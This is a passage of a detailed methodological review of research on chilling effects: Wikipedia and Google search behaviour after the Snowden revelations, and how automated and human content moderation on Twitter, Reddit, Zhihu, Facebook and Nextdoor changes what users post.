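Traffic to the whole English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% in June 2013. Penney subtracts this from the drop of nearly 25% for the 47 articles, which leaves about 10 percentage points to attribute to surveillance. Penney also makes a closer comparison, between 30 terrorism articles with high privacy ratings and two other groups of articles drawn from the same government list. One group covers domestic security topics, such as the coast guard and the border patrol, and the other covers infrastructure, such as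 airports and bridges.

| Articles | Sudden drop in monthly views | Share of May 2013 views | Monthly gain or loss in views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism, without Hamas | 693,617 | 24% | From +41,421 to −26,092 |
| 30 of these with high privacy ratings | 225,867 | 26% | From +26,130 to −12,030 |
| 23 on domestic security | 90,921 | 19% | No clear change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 12,721 | 2% | No clear change |
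| All of English Wikipedia | 1.54 billion | 15% | No clear change |

Traffic to the infrastructure articles barely fell, which supports a chilling effect. The evidence from the security articles is less clear. Penney describes their 19% drop as not statistically significant, but the accompanying table shows that it was (p = 0.010, meaning that a drop this large would appear about 1% of the time if nothing had changed). After a correction for autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the drop shrinks to 7% and is no longer significant. With the same correction, traffic to the sensitive terrorism articles still drops by 25%.

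Penney fits each group separately and notes which drops are significant, but comparing the drops with each other is a better test. If the groups are treated as independent, the gap between the 30 sensitive articles and the infrastructure articles is 24 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points based on the published standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap between the sensitive articles and the security articles is 18 points after the correction, with a margin of about 25, so there may be no real difference between them.

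One comparison in the published results counts against the surveillance explanation. Because the model is linear, subtracting the drop in views for the 30 sensitive articles from the drop for all 47 gives the drop for the other 17, which is 467,750 views, or roughly 23% of their May total. Most of these 17 articles are about countries and broad subjects that raters considered less sensitive, such as Nigeria, Pakistan and nationalism. If readers were avoiding articles that might get them into trouble, views of the 30 sensitive articles should have fallen much more than views of the others, but they fell by 26%, only about 3 points more.

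After June 2013, the 30 terrorism articles lost readers at about the same rate as the articles on infrastructure such as airports and bridges. The terrorism articles lost about 12,030 views a month, or 1.9% of their level just after the June drop. The infrastructure articles had been losing 11,080 a month since the start of 2012, or 1.9% of their level in May 2013. The later decline in terrorism articles is therefore less unusual than it looks, but it is unclear why they had been gaining readers before June 2013.

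### Phones, bombs and summer holidays

One reason for a steady decline is that readers were switching to phones. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers*, a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, points out that Penney counted only desktop views. Someone who read about the Taliban on a laptop in 2012 and on a phone in 2014 would look like a lost reader. This shift was gradual, so it can't easily explain a drop of a quarter in a single month, but it makes the later decline poor evidence of a lasting chilling effect.

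The estimate that surveillance explains 10 percentage points of the fall in traffic to the terrorism articles comes from subtracting the 15% fall for Wikipedia as a whole from the 25% fall for those articles. The 15% figure includes phone traffic but the 25% figure doesn't, which also weakens the estimate. If desktop traffic to the whole site fell by more than 15%, less than 10 points would remain.

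News could explain the earlier rise. The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the first Snowden story, probably sent many people to Wikipedia's articles on terrorism, jihad and homemade bombs. Extra views in April and May would tilt the first line upwards and make the drop in June look bigger. Penney removed the effect of the Gaza wars but did not adjust for news about the other topics. Refitting the model without April and May 2013, or with a monthly count of news stories on each topic, would show how much this affects the result.

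June is also when many schools and universities start their summer break. The study's 17 months of data before the revelations include only one earlier June, too few to establish how traffic normally changes at that time of year. Fewer student readers would fit the similar falls in traffic for Nigeria and car bombs, and perhaps the dip across Wikipedia. But students presumably read about bridges and electric power too, and traffic to the infrastructure articles hardly changed.

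Monthly data is coarse for this purpose. The model has to estimate four numbers from 32 data points, and all of June 2013 counts as after the revelations, although its first five days came before them. Daily counts, which were available from the same source, could show whether readers left on 6 June, when the stories appeared, or gradually as term ended. The counts do not record where readers were, so they can't show whether Americans reacted more than people in other countries. They also can't show whether someone who avoided the Wikipedia article read about the same subject elsewhere.

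Some readers probably stayed away because of the revelations, given the timing and the contrast with infrastructure articles. But the drops of 25% and 30% also include the effects of everything else that changed between spring and summer 2013, so they are not good estimates of the size of the chilling effect.

### What people typed into Google

Penney borrowed the idea of using the revelations as a natural experiment from an earlier study of Google searches. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked 282 search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, Google's 50 most popular searches of 2013, and a list of embarrassing but politically harmless searches suggested by young people at a start-up centre.

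Almost 6,000 Mechanical Turk workers then each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble with the government or with a friend. The ratings were necessary because some government keywords, such as "agriculture" on the Homeland Security list, are not frightening. They let Marthews and Tucker test whether searches for risky terms fell more than searches for other terms, which is a form of difference-in-differences.

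The estimated size of the effect differs between versions of the paper. Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, published a note from Tucker reporting a fall of around 5% in US searches for government-sensitive terms, and Penney later used 5% as a benchmark. The April 2015 revision, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, reports a fall of roughly 10% for terms rated as likely to cause trouble with the government. The 10% figure is better to quote because it comes from the later analysis, but the change between versions is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

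In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that might interest the government. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". Marthews and Tucker tried different time windows and accounted for the amount of news coverage, which Penney's Wikipedia study did not do. Tucker had not expected to find an effect, while Marthews, who ran a privacy campaign group, thought there might be one.

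StatsChat (2014), a statistics blog, complicated the early US results by pointing out that other categories of search terms showed a similar fall. Penney's 17 less sensitive articles present much the same difficulty. If searches fell for terms that nobody associates with terrorism, fear of the NSA can't be the whole explanation.

The data come from Google Trends, which gives each term an index from 0 to 100 instead of a number of searches. The index measures a term's share of all searches, so if total searches grow by 5% while searches for "anthrax" stay the same, the index for "anthrax" falls by nearly 5%. Comparing sensitive terms with neutral ones largely removes this problem, since growth in the total affects both. But researchers still cannot convert a 10% fall in the index into a number of searches that people decided not to make.

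Some people may have switched to other search engines. DuckDuckGo, which advertises its privacy, grew after the revelations, but at the end of 2013 its traffic was still only 0.4% of Google's. That is too small to explain a 10% fall in ordinary searches. Switching could matter more for sensitive searches, because people who switched for privacy may have been the most likely to make them. Google's figures are also a poor guide to some of the countries. In China, Google was not among the top two search engines, and many of its users there connected through services that made them appear to be in another country.

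### Interest in privacy soon faded

Other evidence suggests that the revelations had little lasting effect on the public. Preibusch (2015), in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, using the three weeks before the first stories as a baseline. The share of people searching for "privacy" on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after those stories. By comparison, the birth of Prince George in July raised the share searching for the royal baby by 1.5 points in one day.

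Some people did take an interest, but it soon faded, even though news coverage of surveillance continued throughout. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23% but were back to normal by the second week, and views of its article on surveillance rose by 75% but were back to normal by the fifth. Use of Tor, a network that hides what people do online, grew by up to 10% between the third and fifth weeks, or at most 15,000 extra users. Preibusch attributes a much larger rise in September to criminals misusing the network, not to ordinary people's fears.

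These findings concern different behaviour from the other two studies, so the results do not directly contradict each other. A person who decides not to look up car bombs doesn't need to search for "privacy" or install any software. Avoiding a topic is easy for a reader who was only mildly curious, whereas using Tor takes some effort. Many people could therefore avoid sensitive subjects even if few took steps to protect themselves.

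Still, Preibusch's findings make a large and permanent effect harder to believe. If a quarter of the people who read about terrorism were still avoiding the topic a year later, one might expect more of them to have shown some interest in privacy. A short-lived reaction from a smaller group fits all three studies better.

### A company instead of a government

In March 2012, more than a year before the Snowden stories, Google began combining the information it held on each user across its services. This is closer than government surveillance to the situation of someone using a moderated platform, since the observer was a company and nobody faced prosecution. The change also had a clear date, and researchers used Google Trends data to measure its effect with a difference-in-differences comparison. They compared searches for sensitive terms, including "HIV", "bankruptcy", "suicide" and "strip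 club", with popular searches such as "weather", "Netflix" and "YouTube".

In the one to two months after the revelations, sensitive searches fell by 3% to 7% relative to the comparison terms. Health-related searches fell the most, which is worrying because they might have helped someone. The reaction was no stronger in states with more privacy laws, even though people there might care more about privacy.

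This design works only if the two groups of terms would have followed the same path had Google changed nothing. That is a strong assumption for searches as different as "alcoholics anonymous" and "Netflix". If searches for terms like "Netflix" grew by 5% that spring while sensitive searches stayed level, the comparison would show a fall of about 5% in sensitive searches even though nobody had become more cautious. An effect measured over two months may also have disappeared by the third.

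### Downloading the same data 40 times

Google Trends has another weakness. To save time, Google calculates the index from a random sample of searches, so the same request made on different days returns somewhat different numbers. Researchers rarely took this into account when these studies appeared, and most download the data once and treat the result as fixed.

Ale, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Samples Shape Significance*, measured how much Google's sampling affects the results of studies that use Google Trends. They found 73 such studies in nine leading economics journals, 24 of which provided enough material to repeat the analysis. For each of the 24, they downloaded the same data on 40 different days and reran the original calculations each time. The 91 original results yielded 3,640 new estimates, which differed from the published ones only because Google had drawn a different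 sample.

| | Published results | New estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant at the 5% level | 85% | 55% |
| Average t-statistic, relative to the published one | 100% | 69% |
| Average size of effect, relative to the published one | 100% | 88% |
| Opposite direction to the published result | – | 9% |

A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant when its t-statistic is above about 2. About half of the new t-statistics would have been smaller than the published ones if the published results had been typical draws, but 70% were. The likely reason is that a lucky sample gives a clearer result, and clear results are more likely to be published, even when nobody cheats.

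In 11 of the 24 papers, every result was significant both originally and in all 40 new samples. With each paper weighted equally, the average t-statistic fell by only 12%. The problem tended to be worst in papers that used daily data, rarely searched terms or several separate requests to Google Trends.

None of the 73 papers Ale and colleagues screened measures how surveillance or moderation changes what people say or look up. The closest of the 24 they repeated is *Fear and the Safety Net*, which concerns immigration enforcement and people's use of welfare programmes. The published charts do not identify individual papers, so they do not show how well its results held up.

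It would therefore be wrong to reduce Marthews and Tucker's results by 31%. They used weekly data, which did not do noticeably worse than monthly data in the resampling, and random errors should partly cancel out across 282 terms and 11 countries. But some of their terms were probably rare in some of those countries, and rare terms have the noisiest indices. The comparison around Google's 2012 policy change used far fewer terms, so its errors would cancel out less. Repeating both analyses with 40 fresh downloads would take little effort and would show how much random error affected the results. Penney's Wikipedia figures do not have this problem because they count every desktop view.

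### From reading to posting

These studies measured the effect of news about surveillance rather than surveillance itself, as Marthews and Tucker acknowledge. Like Stoycheff's experiment with its reminder, they could not detect caution that people already felt. A study that compared posting before and after a newspaper exposed a platform's filter would likewise miss users who had already become careful after their own posts were removed.

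Reading and posting also differ in who is watching. People usually expect to read alone, so learning that the government can see what they read is a big change. People who post in public already have an audience, which may include their employer and relatives, so one more observer may matter little to them. This is a reason to expect a smaller reaction to a filter than to surveillance.

People can see what a filter does to them, but the NSA's data collection was invisible. Penney notes that nobody seems to have been punished for reading Wikipedia. He therefore prefers the legal scholar Daniel Solove's explanation that surveillance creates a general climate of caution, which Solove compares to pollution. In this account, people avoid a subject because they don't want a record of their interest in it. Users of a moderated platform have more concrete worries, because they have seen posts disappear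 and accounts get suspended. Schauer's theory, in which people weigh the chance of a mistaken penalty, fits them better. They can also learn from experience what the filter allows, which could make them bolder or more careful over time.

Applying Penney's design to a platform would require counting the posts people try to publish, including those that moderation removes. Suppose people publish 1,000 posts a day about a war, and the number of visible posts falls to 800 after the platform announces a stricter filter. If the filter is removing 120 posts a day, people are still trying to publish 920, and only 80 are missing because someone held back or moved elsewhere. An outsider who counts visible posts would put the loss at 200. Wikipedia's traffic figures did not have this problem because the NSA did not block anyone from opening a page. Some of the 80 missing posts might also have been threats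 or propaganda, so researchers would have to estimate how many broke a rule, perhaps from the mix of posts published before the announcement.

The comparison groups are the most useful part of these studies for measuring a filter's effect. If a filter targets posts about a war, posts about football can show what else changed that month, and posts about the war that are nowhere near breaking a rule can show whether users have become cautious about the topic more broadly. The groups should differ in risk but have similar audiences, seasonal patterns and news interest, which was not quite true of Penney's terrorism and infrastructure articles. Platforms change their filters often and seldom announce it, so there may be no equivalent of 6 June 2013. However, researchers can build a time series for each account around the day the software first removed one of its posts.

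## Do people post less after an automated removal?

Researchers follow the same accounts before and after a removal, treating the day each account lost a post or received a notice as day zero, and compare how much people posted before and after that day. Because day zero falls on different dates for different accounts, a single news event distorts the results less than it would in a study built around one date. Comparing each person with themselves also accounts for the fact that some people always post more than others. The design's weakness is that removals usually follow something the person did, and whatever led to that may have changed how much they posted even without the removal.

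### Copyright bots on Twitter

*Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?* (Matias, Mou and colleagues, 2023) followed 9,818 accounts on Twitter, now X, that had received takedown notices from copyright enforcement bots. The accounts sent 5,171,111 tweets during the study, or about 527 each. The team found the accounts through Lumen, a database of takedown notices. Penney, a co-author, told Lumen that the notices dated from January and February 2020.

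People tweeted less on average after a notice (p < 0.001). Their daily number of public tweets also went from rising to falling (p < 0.001).

These p-values are good evidence that tweeting fell, but not that it fell by much. The paper's abstract gives no effect size, and in a study this large even a small change can have a tiny p-value. For example, if the change in daily tweets varied between accounts with a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the average change would be 5/√9,818 ≈ 0.05. A fall of 0.17 tweets a day, or about one tweet every six days, would then be enough for p < 0.001.

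A count of all tweets doesn't distinguish deterrence, such as fewer pirated football clips, from a chilling effect, such as fewer of people's own jokes about football. Platforms are also expected under US law to close the accounts of repeat infringers, so a fall in tweets may come partly from closed accounts rather than from caution. As with the notice in Penney's survey, the legal threat probably makes people more cautious than an ordinary removal would.

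### Busy spells end by themselves

Software is more likely to remove something a person wrote when they are posting a lot, because it has more posts to check. Ordinary weeks tend to follow unusually busy ones, so posting would often fall after a removal even if the removal discouraged no one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

For example, suppose someone writes 5 posts in a quiet week and 15 in a busy one, and the two kinds of week are equally common and come in random order. If every post has the same small chance of removal, three quarters of removals will happen in busy weeks, because three quarters of the posts do. The average number of posts in a week with a removal is

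(0.25 × 5) + (0.75 × 15) = 12.5.

The average in the following week is 10, so a study that compared the two weeks would find a 20% drop even though the removal had no effect.

A longer baseline shrinks the false drop. Averaging the four weeks up to and including the removal gives about 10.6 posts a week and a false drop of 6%. But real busy spells can last for weeks, as during an election, so even a four-week baseline may consist mostly of busy weeks. A delay between a post and its removal makes this worse, because more of the busy spell then falls in the "before" period. If a copyright notice arrives a week or two after the tweet it concerns, for example, most of the busy spell may already be over.

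Posting also builds up during a busy spell before it dies down. If removals cluster around the peaks, average posting will rise until the day of the removal and fall afterward, which is the same change that Matias and colleagues found. The notices may still have caused much of the decline, but this pattern is weaker evidence of that than it looks. When Matias and colleagues published preliminary results in 2020, they were planning a follow-up with a matched comparison group, which could help show whether the notices caused the decline. The 2023 abstract still describes only the interrupted time series.

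Rule-breaking can build up in the same way. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and where human moderators had removed 22,788 comments. Users broke the rules increasingly often before a removal and less often afterwards. The removal may have taught them to follow the rules, or they may have been angriest when they wrote the offending comment and then calmed down.

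### Whom to compare them with

Srinivasan and colleagues used moderators' delays to separate the effect of a removal from the effect of the user's mood. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first comment after it. They made the same comparison, at the same elapsed time, for a matched user whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. If moderators removed Ann's comment after three hours and Ben's after four, Ben's comments just before and after the three-hour mark show how someone in Ann's position changes without a removal.

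This comparison confirmed that a removal made people less likely to break a rule in their next comment. It did not confirm the other improvements that a simple before-and-after analysis suggested, such as less swearing and more persuasive arguments. For example, people wrote longer comments in the same thread after a removal, but so did matched users whose removals had not happened yet.

The method uses only one comment from before the removal and one from after, so it can't measure how often people post. The study also assumes that every removed comment broke a rule, so the improvement it found is deterrence rather than a chilling effect. A study of posting after automated removals would need other comparison groups, each to address a different problem.

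| Comparison group | What it helps to rule out | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Equally busy users with no removal | Busy spells that end by themselves | They may not have been as angry, or as close to breaking a rule |
| Users whose similar post comes down later | The mood behind the post | It covers only the time until their own removal |
| Users whose nearly identical post the filter missed | Both of the above | Researchers need the filter's scores, which Facebook used in its own threshold study |
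| Users whose post the filter hid without telling them | Any effect of losing the audience | It measures only the effect of knowing |

In the example above, suppose moderated users went from 12.5 posts a week to 9, while equally busy users who had nothing removed went from 12.5 to 10. Moderated users posted 3.5 fewer times a week, but subtracting the 2.5-post drop among the other users, to account for the busy spell, leaves a difference of 1 post a week.

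### Bots, people and team accounts on Reddit

*Who, Why, and How* compared automated removals with human ones on a much larger scale. It covered 11,795,036 moderation events on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025, involving about 9.3 million users. In each event, a moderator account publicly explained a removal to a named user. The researchers sorted these accounts into bots, shared "modteam" accounts and personal accounts. Bots sent 86% of the explanations.

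Each user received a self-censorship score between 0 and 1:

P = 1/(1 + e^(1.443(x + 1.846))), where x = ln(posts after / (posts before + 1)).

The extra 1 is for the removed post. The score reaches 0.5 at the cut-off for the steepest 5% of declines, where x is −1.846 (a fall of about 84%).

| Posts before | Posts after | x | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| 19 | 10 | −0.69 | 0.16 |
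| 19 | 3 | −1.90 | 0.52 |

Bots did better than human moderators using either personal or team accounts. The average score after a bot's removal was 0.072 lower than after a removal by a personal account and 0.085 lower than after one by a team account. Team and personal accounts differed by only 0.013. The paper suggests that people take a bot's decision less personally, and that team accounts make an appeal feel impossible because it isn't clear whether they are human or automated.

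A gap of 0.085 is hard to convert into a number of lost posts. Suppose everyone wrote 19 posts before the removal, and users moderated by bots wrote 19 again afterward. The gap would be about this size if every user moderated by a team account dropped to 10 posts, which would cut that group's posts by 47%. It would also be about this size if 19% of the group dropped to 3 posts and the rest didn't change, which would cut the group's posts by only 16%.

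The bots also tended to give different reasons for removals. About 55% of their explanations concerned account issues, such as an account that was too new or had too little "karma" (points earned from other users' votes), compared with 18% for team accounts and 15% for personal accounts. Someone who learns that they need more karma has a good reason to post more, at least elsewhere on Reddit. Harmful or illegal content, which was associated with the highest self-censorship scores, made up 0.5% of the bots' explanations but 7% of the team accounts'.

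The paper partly deals with this by comparing moderators within each type of violation. Bots still had the lowest self-censorship scores, although the gap was modest for formatting mistakes and much larger for harmful content. But the categories are broad. "Harmful or illegal content" includes both copyright infringement and sexting, and human moderators may handle the worse cases within it and leave the obvious ones to bots.

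The researchers identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username. This method would count a human moderator called Abbott as a bot and miss a bot with an ordinary name. If such mistakes are random, they make the groups look more alike than they are, so they are unlikely to have created the gap between them.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the comparison had a post removed and received an explanation, so the study can suggest that bots discourage people less than human moderators do, but not that bots discourage anyone. The appendix provides a rough baseline. Monthly changes in x among Reddit users in general had a mean close to 0 and a standard deviation of 1.023. If these changes followed a bell curve, the average user would score about 0.12 without any moderation. Users who had broken a formatting rule averaged 0.081, and those who had posted harmful or illegal content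 averaged 0.145. On this measure, it isn't obvious that most removals reduced posting.

### Users who never come back

The score doesn't work for someone who stops posting altogether, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The formula adds 1 to the number of earlier posts but not to the number of later ones, and the paper's definition includes no rule for this case.

Users who never posted again would naturally get a score of 1, which the formula approaches as the number of later posts nears zero. But the average score among users who broke a formatting rule was 0.081, so at most 8% of them could have scored 1. That seems low for a site where many people post once and lose interest. If the analysis left out users who never posted again, it missed the largest possible drop in posting. Their omission could also affect the comparison between bots and human moderators, because bots handle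 many new accounts, whose owners may be especially likely to give up.

Adding 1 to the count of later posts as well would avoid the undefined logarithm, and a user who went from 19 posts to none would then score 0.84. But a newcomer whose first post was removed and who never returned would score about 0.07, the same as someone who kept posting as normal. A separate figure for the share of users who never post again would be better.

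Srinivasan and colleagues found that people whose comments moderators had removed were somewhat more likely than other users to abandon ChangeMyView, even after accounting for how active they had been. In their before-and-after analysis, people commented more often after a removal. These results are compatible because the before-and-after analysis included only people who had written at least ten comments after the removal.

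A study that counts only the users who stay after a removal can miss a drop in total posting. For example, 100 users might each write 10 posts a month before a removal. If 20 of them then leave and the other 80 write 11 posts each, the study would report a 10% increase, but the total would have fallen from 1,000 posts a month to 880.

Accounts sometimes go silent after a removal for other reasons. Some users would have lost interest that month anyway, and some may have been banned. Others open a new account and keep posting there. Researchers could account for lost interest by measuring how many similar users leave without a removal, but an outsider has no reliable way to link a person's old and new accounts.

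### People who see someone else's removal

Many people besides the author may see a removal. Three quarters of Penney's survey respondents expected to be more careful after hearing that a friend had received a legal notice, but evidence from Reddit suggests the opposite.

*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) examines r/AskReddit and r/science, two communities with tens of millions of members each. When moderators there remove a post, they sometimes explain why in a comment at the top of the thread. People who have already joined the discussion can still read it. The researchers identified users who had commented in such a thread in June 2022, excluding whoever had submitted the removed post. They matched these bystanders with users who had not commented in any such thread but had similar past activity, removals, votes and vocabulary. The final comparison included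 4,842 bystanders in r/AskReddit, where bots wrote all the explanations, and 4,890 in r/science, where people wrote them.

Over the following six months, onlookers became more active than the matched users, by 0.453 posts a day in r/AskReddit and 0.025 in r/science. Moderators removed about the same share of both groups' later posts, so there was no sign that onlookers had learned to follow the rules better. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that an explanation shows people that a community is well run, which makes them keener to take part.

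The r/AskReddit figure would mean about 80 extra posts per person in six months, which is a lot to attribute to one message about somebody else's post. Much of the difference more likely comes from how the researchers chose the groups. Onlookers had to have commented in June 2022, but the matched users only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months, so some of them had probably stopped posting by June. Matching people on their average activity doesn't solve this, because 60 posts in December count the same as 60 posts in May. A fairer test would use matched users who had also commented in June, in threads without a removal.

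Commenting is also an imperfect sign that someone saw the explanation. Some commenters left the thread before the explanation appeared, and other people read it without commenting.

Even a real increase could include some self-censorship. Comments' share of the onlookers' activity rose by about 20 percentage points afterwards. Jhaver and colleagues mention that users may think moderators watch new posts more closely than comments, and switch to comments to avoid being moderated. Someone who did this would look more engaged in the data even though they no longer started discussions.

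Explanations seem to work differently on people whose posts are removed. In a 2019 survey by Jhaver and three other researchers, Reddit users who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to consider posting again. But an earlier study of Reddit activity, which Jhaver and colleagues cite, found that moderated users posted less after receiving explanations. The results may differ because the survey, like Penney's, measured intentions rather than actual posting.

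*Balancing Acts*, another Reddit study, looked at what people learn from their own removals and from other people's. According to a summary by UF Warrington College of Business, it covered about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 communities. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts got more upvotes, especially if they had been given a reason. The study treats upvotes as a sign of quality. But a post can also get more upvotes by saying what the community already thinks, and Penney counts that kind of conformity as a chilling effect.

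### When Zhihu switched off its comments

A removal might also make people cautious about activities that nobody has moderated. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested this in *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2025), using Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site. On 20 December 2021, Beijing's internet regulator told Zhihu to clean up its content. The same day, Zhihu hid all existing comments and blocked new ones without explaining why. It restored comments a week later, after moderating some. People could post answers throughout, so a fall in answers would be a spillover from the comment shutdown. The shutdown was much broader than an automated removal, but users similarly had to guess the cause.

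The researchers followed 7,969 questions posted in the week before the shutdown and compared them with similar questions from three months earlier. They report that the number of answers fell by 2.1% during the shutdown and by 4% in the three weeks after it. The decline was mostly in questions about social topics, such as news and relationships, where answers are more likely to cause trouble. They found no clear change for professional topics such as engineering and law.

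The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. When the researchers used questions from one month earlier as the comparison group, the estimated effect during the shutdown was about 25 times as large as the other estimate. The two estimates agree only in direction, though the paper calls them consistent.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. Most questions receive no new answers on most days, so the researchers presumably added 1 to each count before taking logarithms. A 4% fall in "answers plus one" can be a much bigger fall in answers. For a question that averaged 0.10 answers a day, that would mean a drop of about 44%, to 0.056.

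Zhang and colleagues found that the number of regular answers fell while harmful ones did not change significantly, which they regard as particularly good evidence of a chilling effect. However, only 7% of the answers were harmful, and the analysis split these into six categories, so a change in any one category would have been hard to detect. The estimated falls for the six categories in the three weeks after the shutdown add up to about a tenth of the fall for regular answers. Since there were about 13 regular answers for every harmful one, harmful answers may have fallen by at least as large a percentage.

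Some of the decline came from lower viewership rather than fear. Fewer people viewed the questions while comments were hidden, so others had less reason to answer them. The researchers attribute 26% of the fall during the shutdown to this, but only 8% of the fall afterwards. People may also answer partly because they enjoy the discussion in the comments, although this can't easily explain why the decline continued after comments returned.

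The answers people did write after the shutdown were about 13% longer, slightly more similar to the existing answers, and more popular with readers. Zhang and colleagues think contributors were being careful to avoid misunderstandings. Alternatively, casual contributors may have left while the more dedicated ones wrote the same kind of answers as before. Comparing each person's answers before and after the shutdown would show whether individuals changed how they wrote.

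## What do threshold comparisons and randomised trials add?

Researchers who follow accounts after a removal struggle to find similar users who had nothing removed. They can find them near a filter's threshold, because people whose comments score just below it are probably about as angry and busy as those whose comments score just above it. Randomised trials create similar groups by lottery, so researchers can also study people whose posts are nowhere near a threshold.

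### Dividing one jump by another

A threshold seldom decides everything. Other users report some comments that score below it, and other systems exempt some comments that score above it. Crossing the threshold therefore raises the chance of removal without taking it from 0% to 100%. Researchers call this a fuzzy regression discontinuity, and estimate

effect of one removal = jump in later behaviour / jump in the chance of removal.

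As a made-up example, suppose a platform removes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 60% of those just above it. In the following week, people just below the threshold write 5.0 comments on average and people just above it write 4.8. The estimate is

(4.8 − 5.0) / (0.60 − 0.10) = −0.2 / 0.50 = −0.4,

so one removal costs 0.4 comments. The division is necessary because crossing the threshold made no difference to half of the people. Out of 100 people just above it, about 50 lost a comment because of its score, and the 100 together wrote 20 fewer comments. If the whole loss comes from those 50, each of them wrote 0.4 fewer.

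The result applies only to people whose comment was removed because of its score, not to those whose comment someone would have reported anyway. It is also valid only if nothing else changes at the threshold. If users could see their scores and reword a comment until it passed, the people just below the threshold would be more careful than those just above it, and the comparison would fail.

### Facebook's two thresholds

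*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applies this method to 412 million public comments that American adults wrote on Facebook from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed a lower threshold, Facebook hid the comment unless people changed a setting to show all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Authors with another recent violation also could not post for a day.

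The researchers took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and gave more weight to the comments closest to it. They then counted the user's posts and comments over the next 7, 14, 21 or 28 days, and how many of those comments Facebook hid or deleted.

Hiding a comment had no clear effect on either count. Among users with no recent violation, it changed the number of posts and comments in the first week by −0.6, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 0.3. Deletion had a much larger effect on the same kind of user:

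| Days after the comment | Change in posts and comments (95% interval) | Change after subtracting the earlier gap | Change in comments hidden or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) | −4.4 | −0.12 |
| 14 | −5.7 (−9.3 to −2.2) | −5.2 | −0.14 |
| 21 | −4.0 (−9.4 to 1.5) | −4.5 | −0.20 |
| 28 | −2.0 (−10.1 to 6.1) | −5.7 | −0.19 |

Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold averaged 13 posts and comments in the first week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 comments per user. Relative to these averages, a deletion cut posting by roughly 35% and later violations by roughly 50%.

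Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the effect on posting wore off while the effect on rule-breaking lasted. The estimated loss of posts and comments shrinks to 2.0 by day 28, but that estimate is very imprecise, and its interval includes a loss twice as large as the first week's. The counts are also cumulative, so if users wrote 4.6 fewer comments in the first week and then went back to normal, their total would still be down by 4.6 on day 28. The loss could shrink only if they later posted more than usual.

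The apparent catching up is probably noise. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on the weeks before the comment, when there should be no difference. In the 28-day sample, users just above the threshold had already been posting more, by an estimated 3.7 posts and comments, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The third column of the table subtracts these earlier gaps, and the loss there stays at around 5 throughout. The subtraction adds noise, but the results most naturally suggest that a deletion reduces a user's activity by about five posts or comments, mostly in the first week, and that users then return to their usual rate.

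For users with another recent violation, the estimated losses of posts and comments ranged from 3.4 to 11.1, but none was statistically significant. The sample included fewer than 30,000 such users.

### Would the missing comments have broken a rule?

Facebook's figures limit how much of the loss could be deterred rule-breaking, although they can't show which comments went missing. In the first week, users wrote about 4.6 fewer posts and comments, and only about 0.12 of these (3%) were comments that Facebook would have hidden or deleted. Some of the rest would have broken a rule without Facebook detecting it. But even if Facebook caught only one violation in ten, rule-breaking would explain about 1.2 of the missing posts and comments, leaving more than 3 that would have broken no rule.

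Part of the fall in violations follows from users posting less. If users had cut comments of every kind by 35%, violations would also have fallen by 35%, or about 0.08, which is roughly two thirds of the actual fall. The rest suggests that users also changed what they wrote.

"Violations" here means comments that Facebook's systems acted on, including mistakes. Facebook acknowledges in its policy that people often threaten violence without meaning it. If the classifier wrongly deletes a joke about murdering one's brother and the author stops making such jokes, the study counts this as better compliance with the rules. It would also count a real threat in coded language as better compliance if the classifier missed it.

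It is also unclear why people posted less. They may have feared another deletion, been annoyed with Facebook, or had no replies to answer. The lack of replies is the least likely explanation, because Facebook had already hidden comments just below the deletion threshold from most readers, so commenters on both sides of the threshold had lost most of their audience. Those above it differed mainly in having their comment deleted and receiving a warning. Fear or annoyance is therefore more plausible, but the drop in posting would be a chilling effect only if fear caused it.

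The study also found that, in threads with 20 or fewer comments, a deletion reduced later comments by people other than the deleted comment's author by 7.4. Facebook would have hidden or deleted about 0.9 of these. A likely explanation is that the deletion prevented an argument, so nobody wrote the replies. Fear was probably not the reason, because Facebook did not tell these people that it had deleted anything. Counting every missing comment as self-censorship would therefore exaggerate the chilling effect.

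### Hiding content from readers on Nextdoor

Later research on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who use their real names, also found little reaction when content was hidden. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* reports two trials with 100,000 users each. In both, Nextdoor hid offensive content from half of the users.

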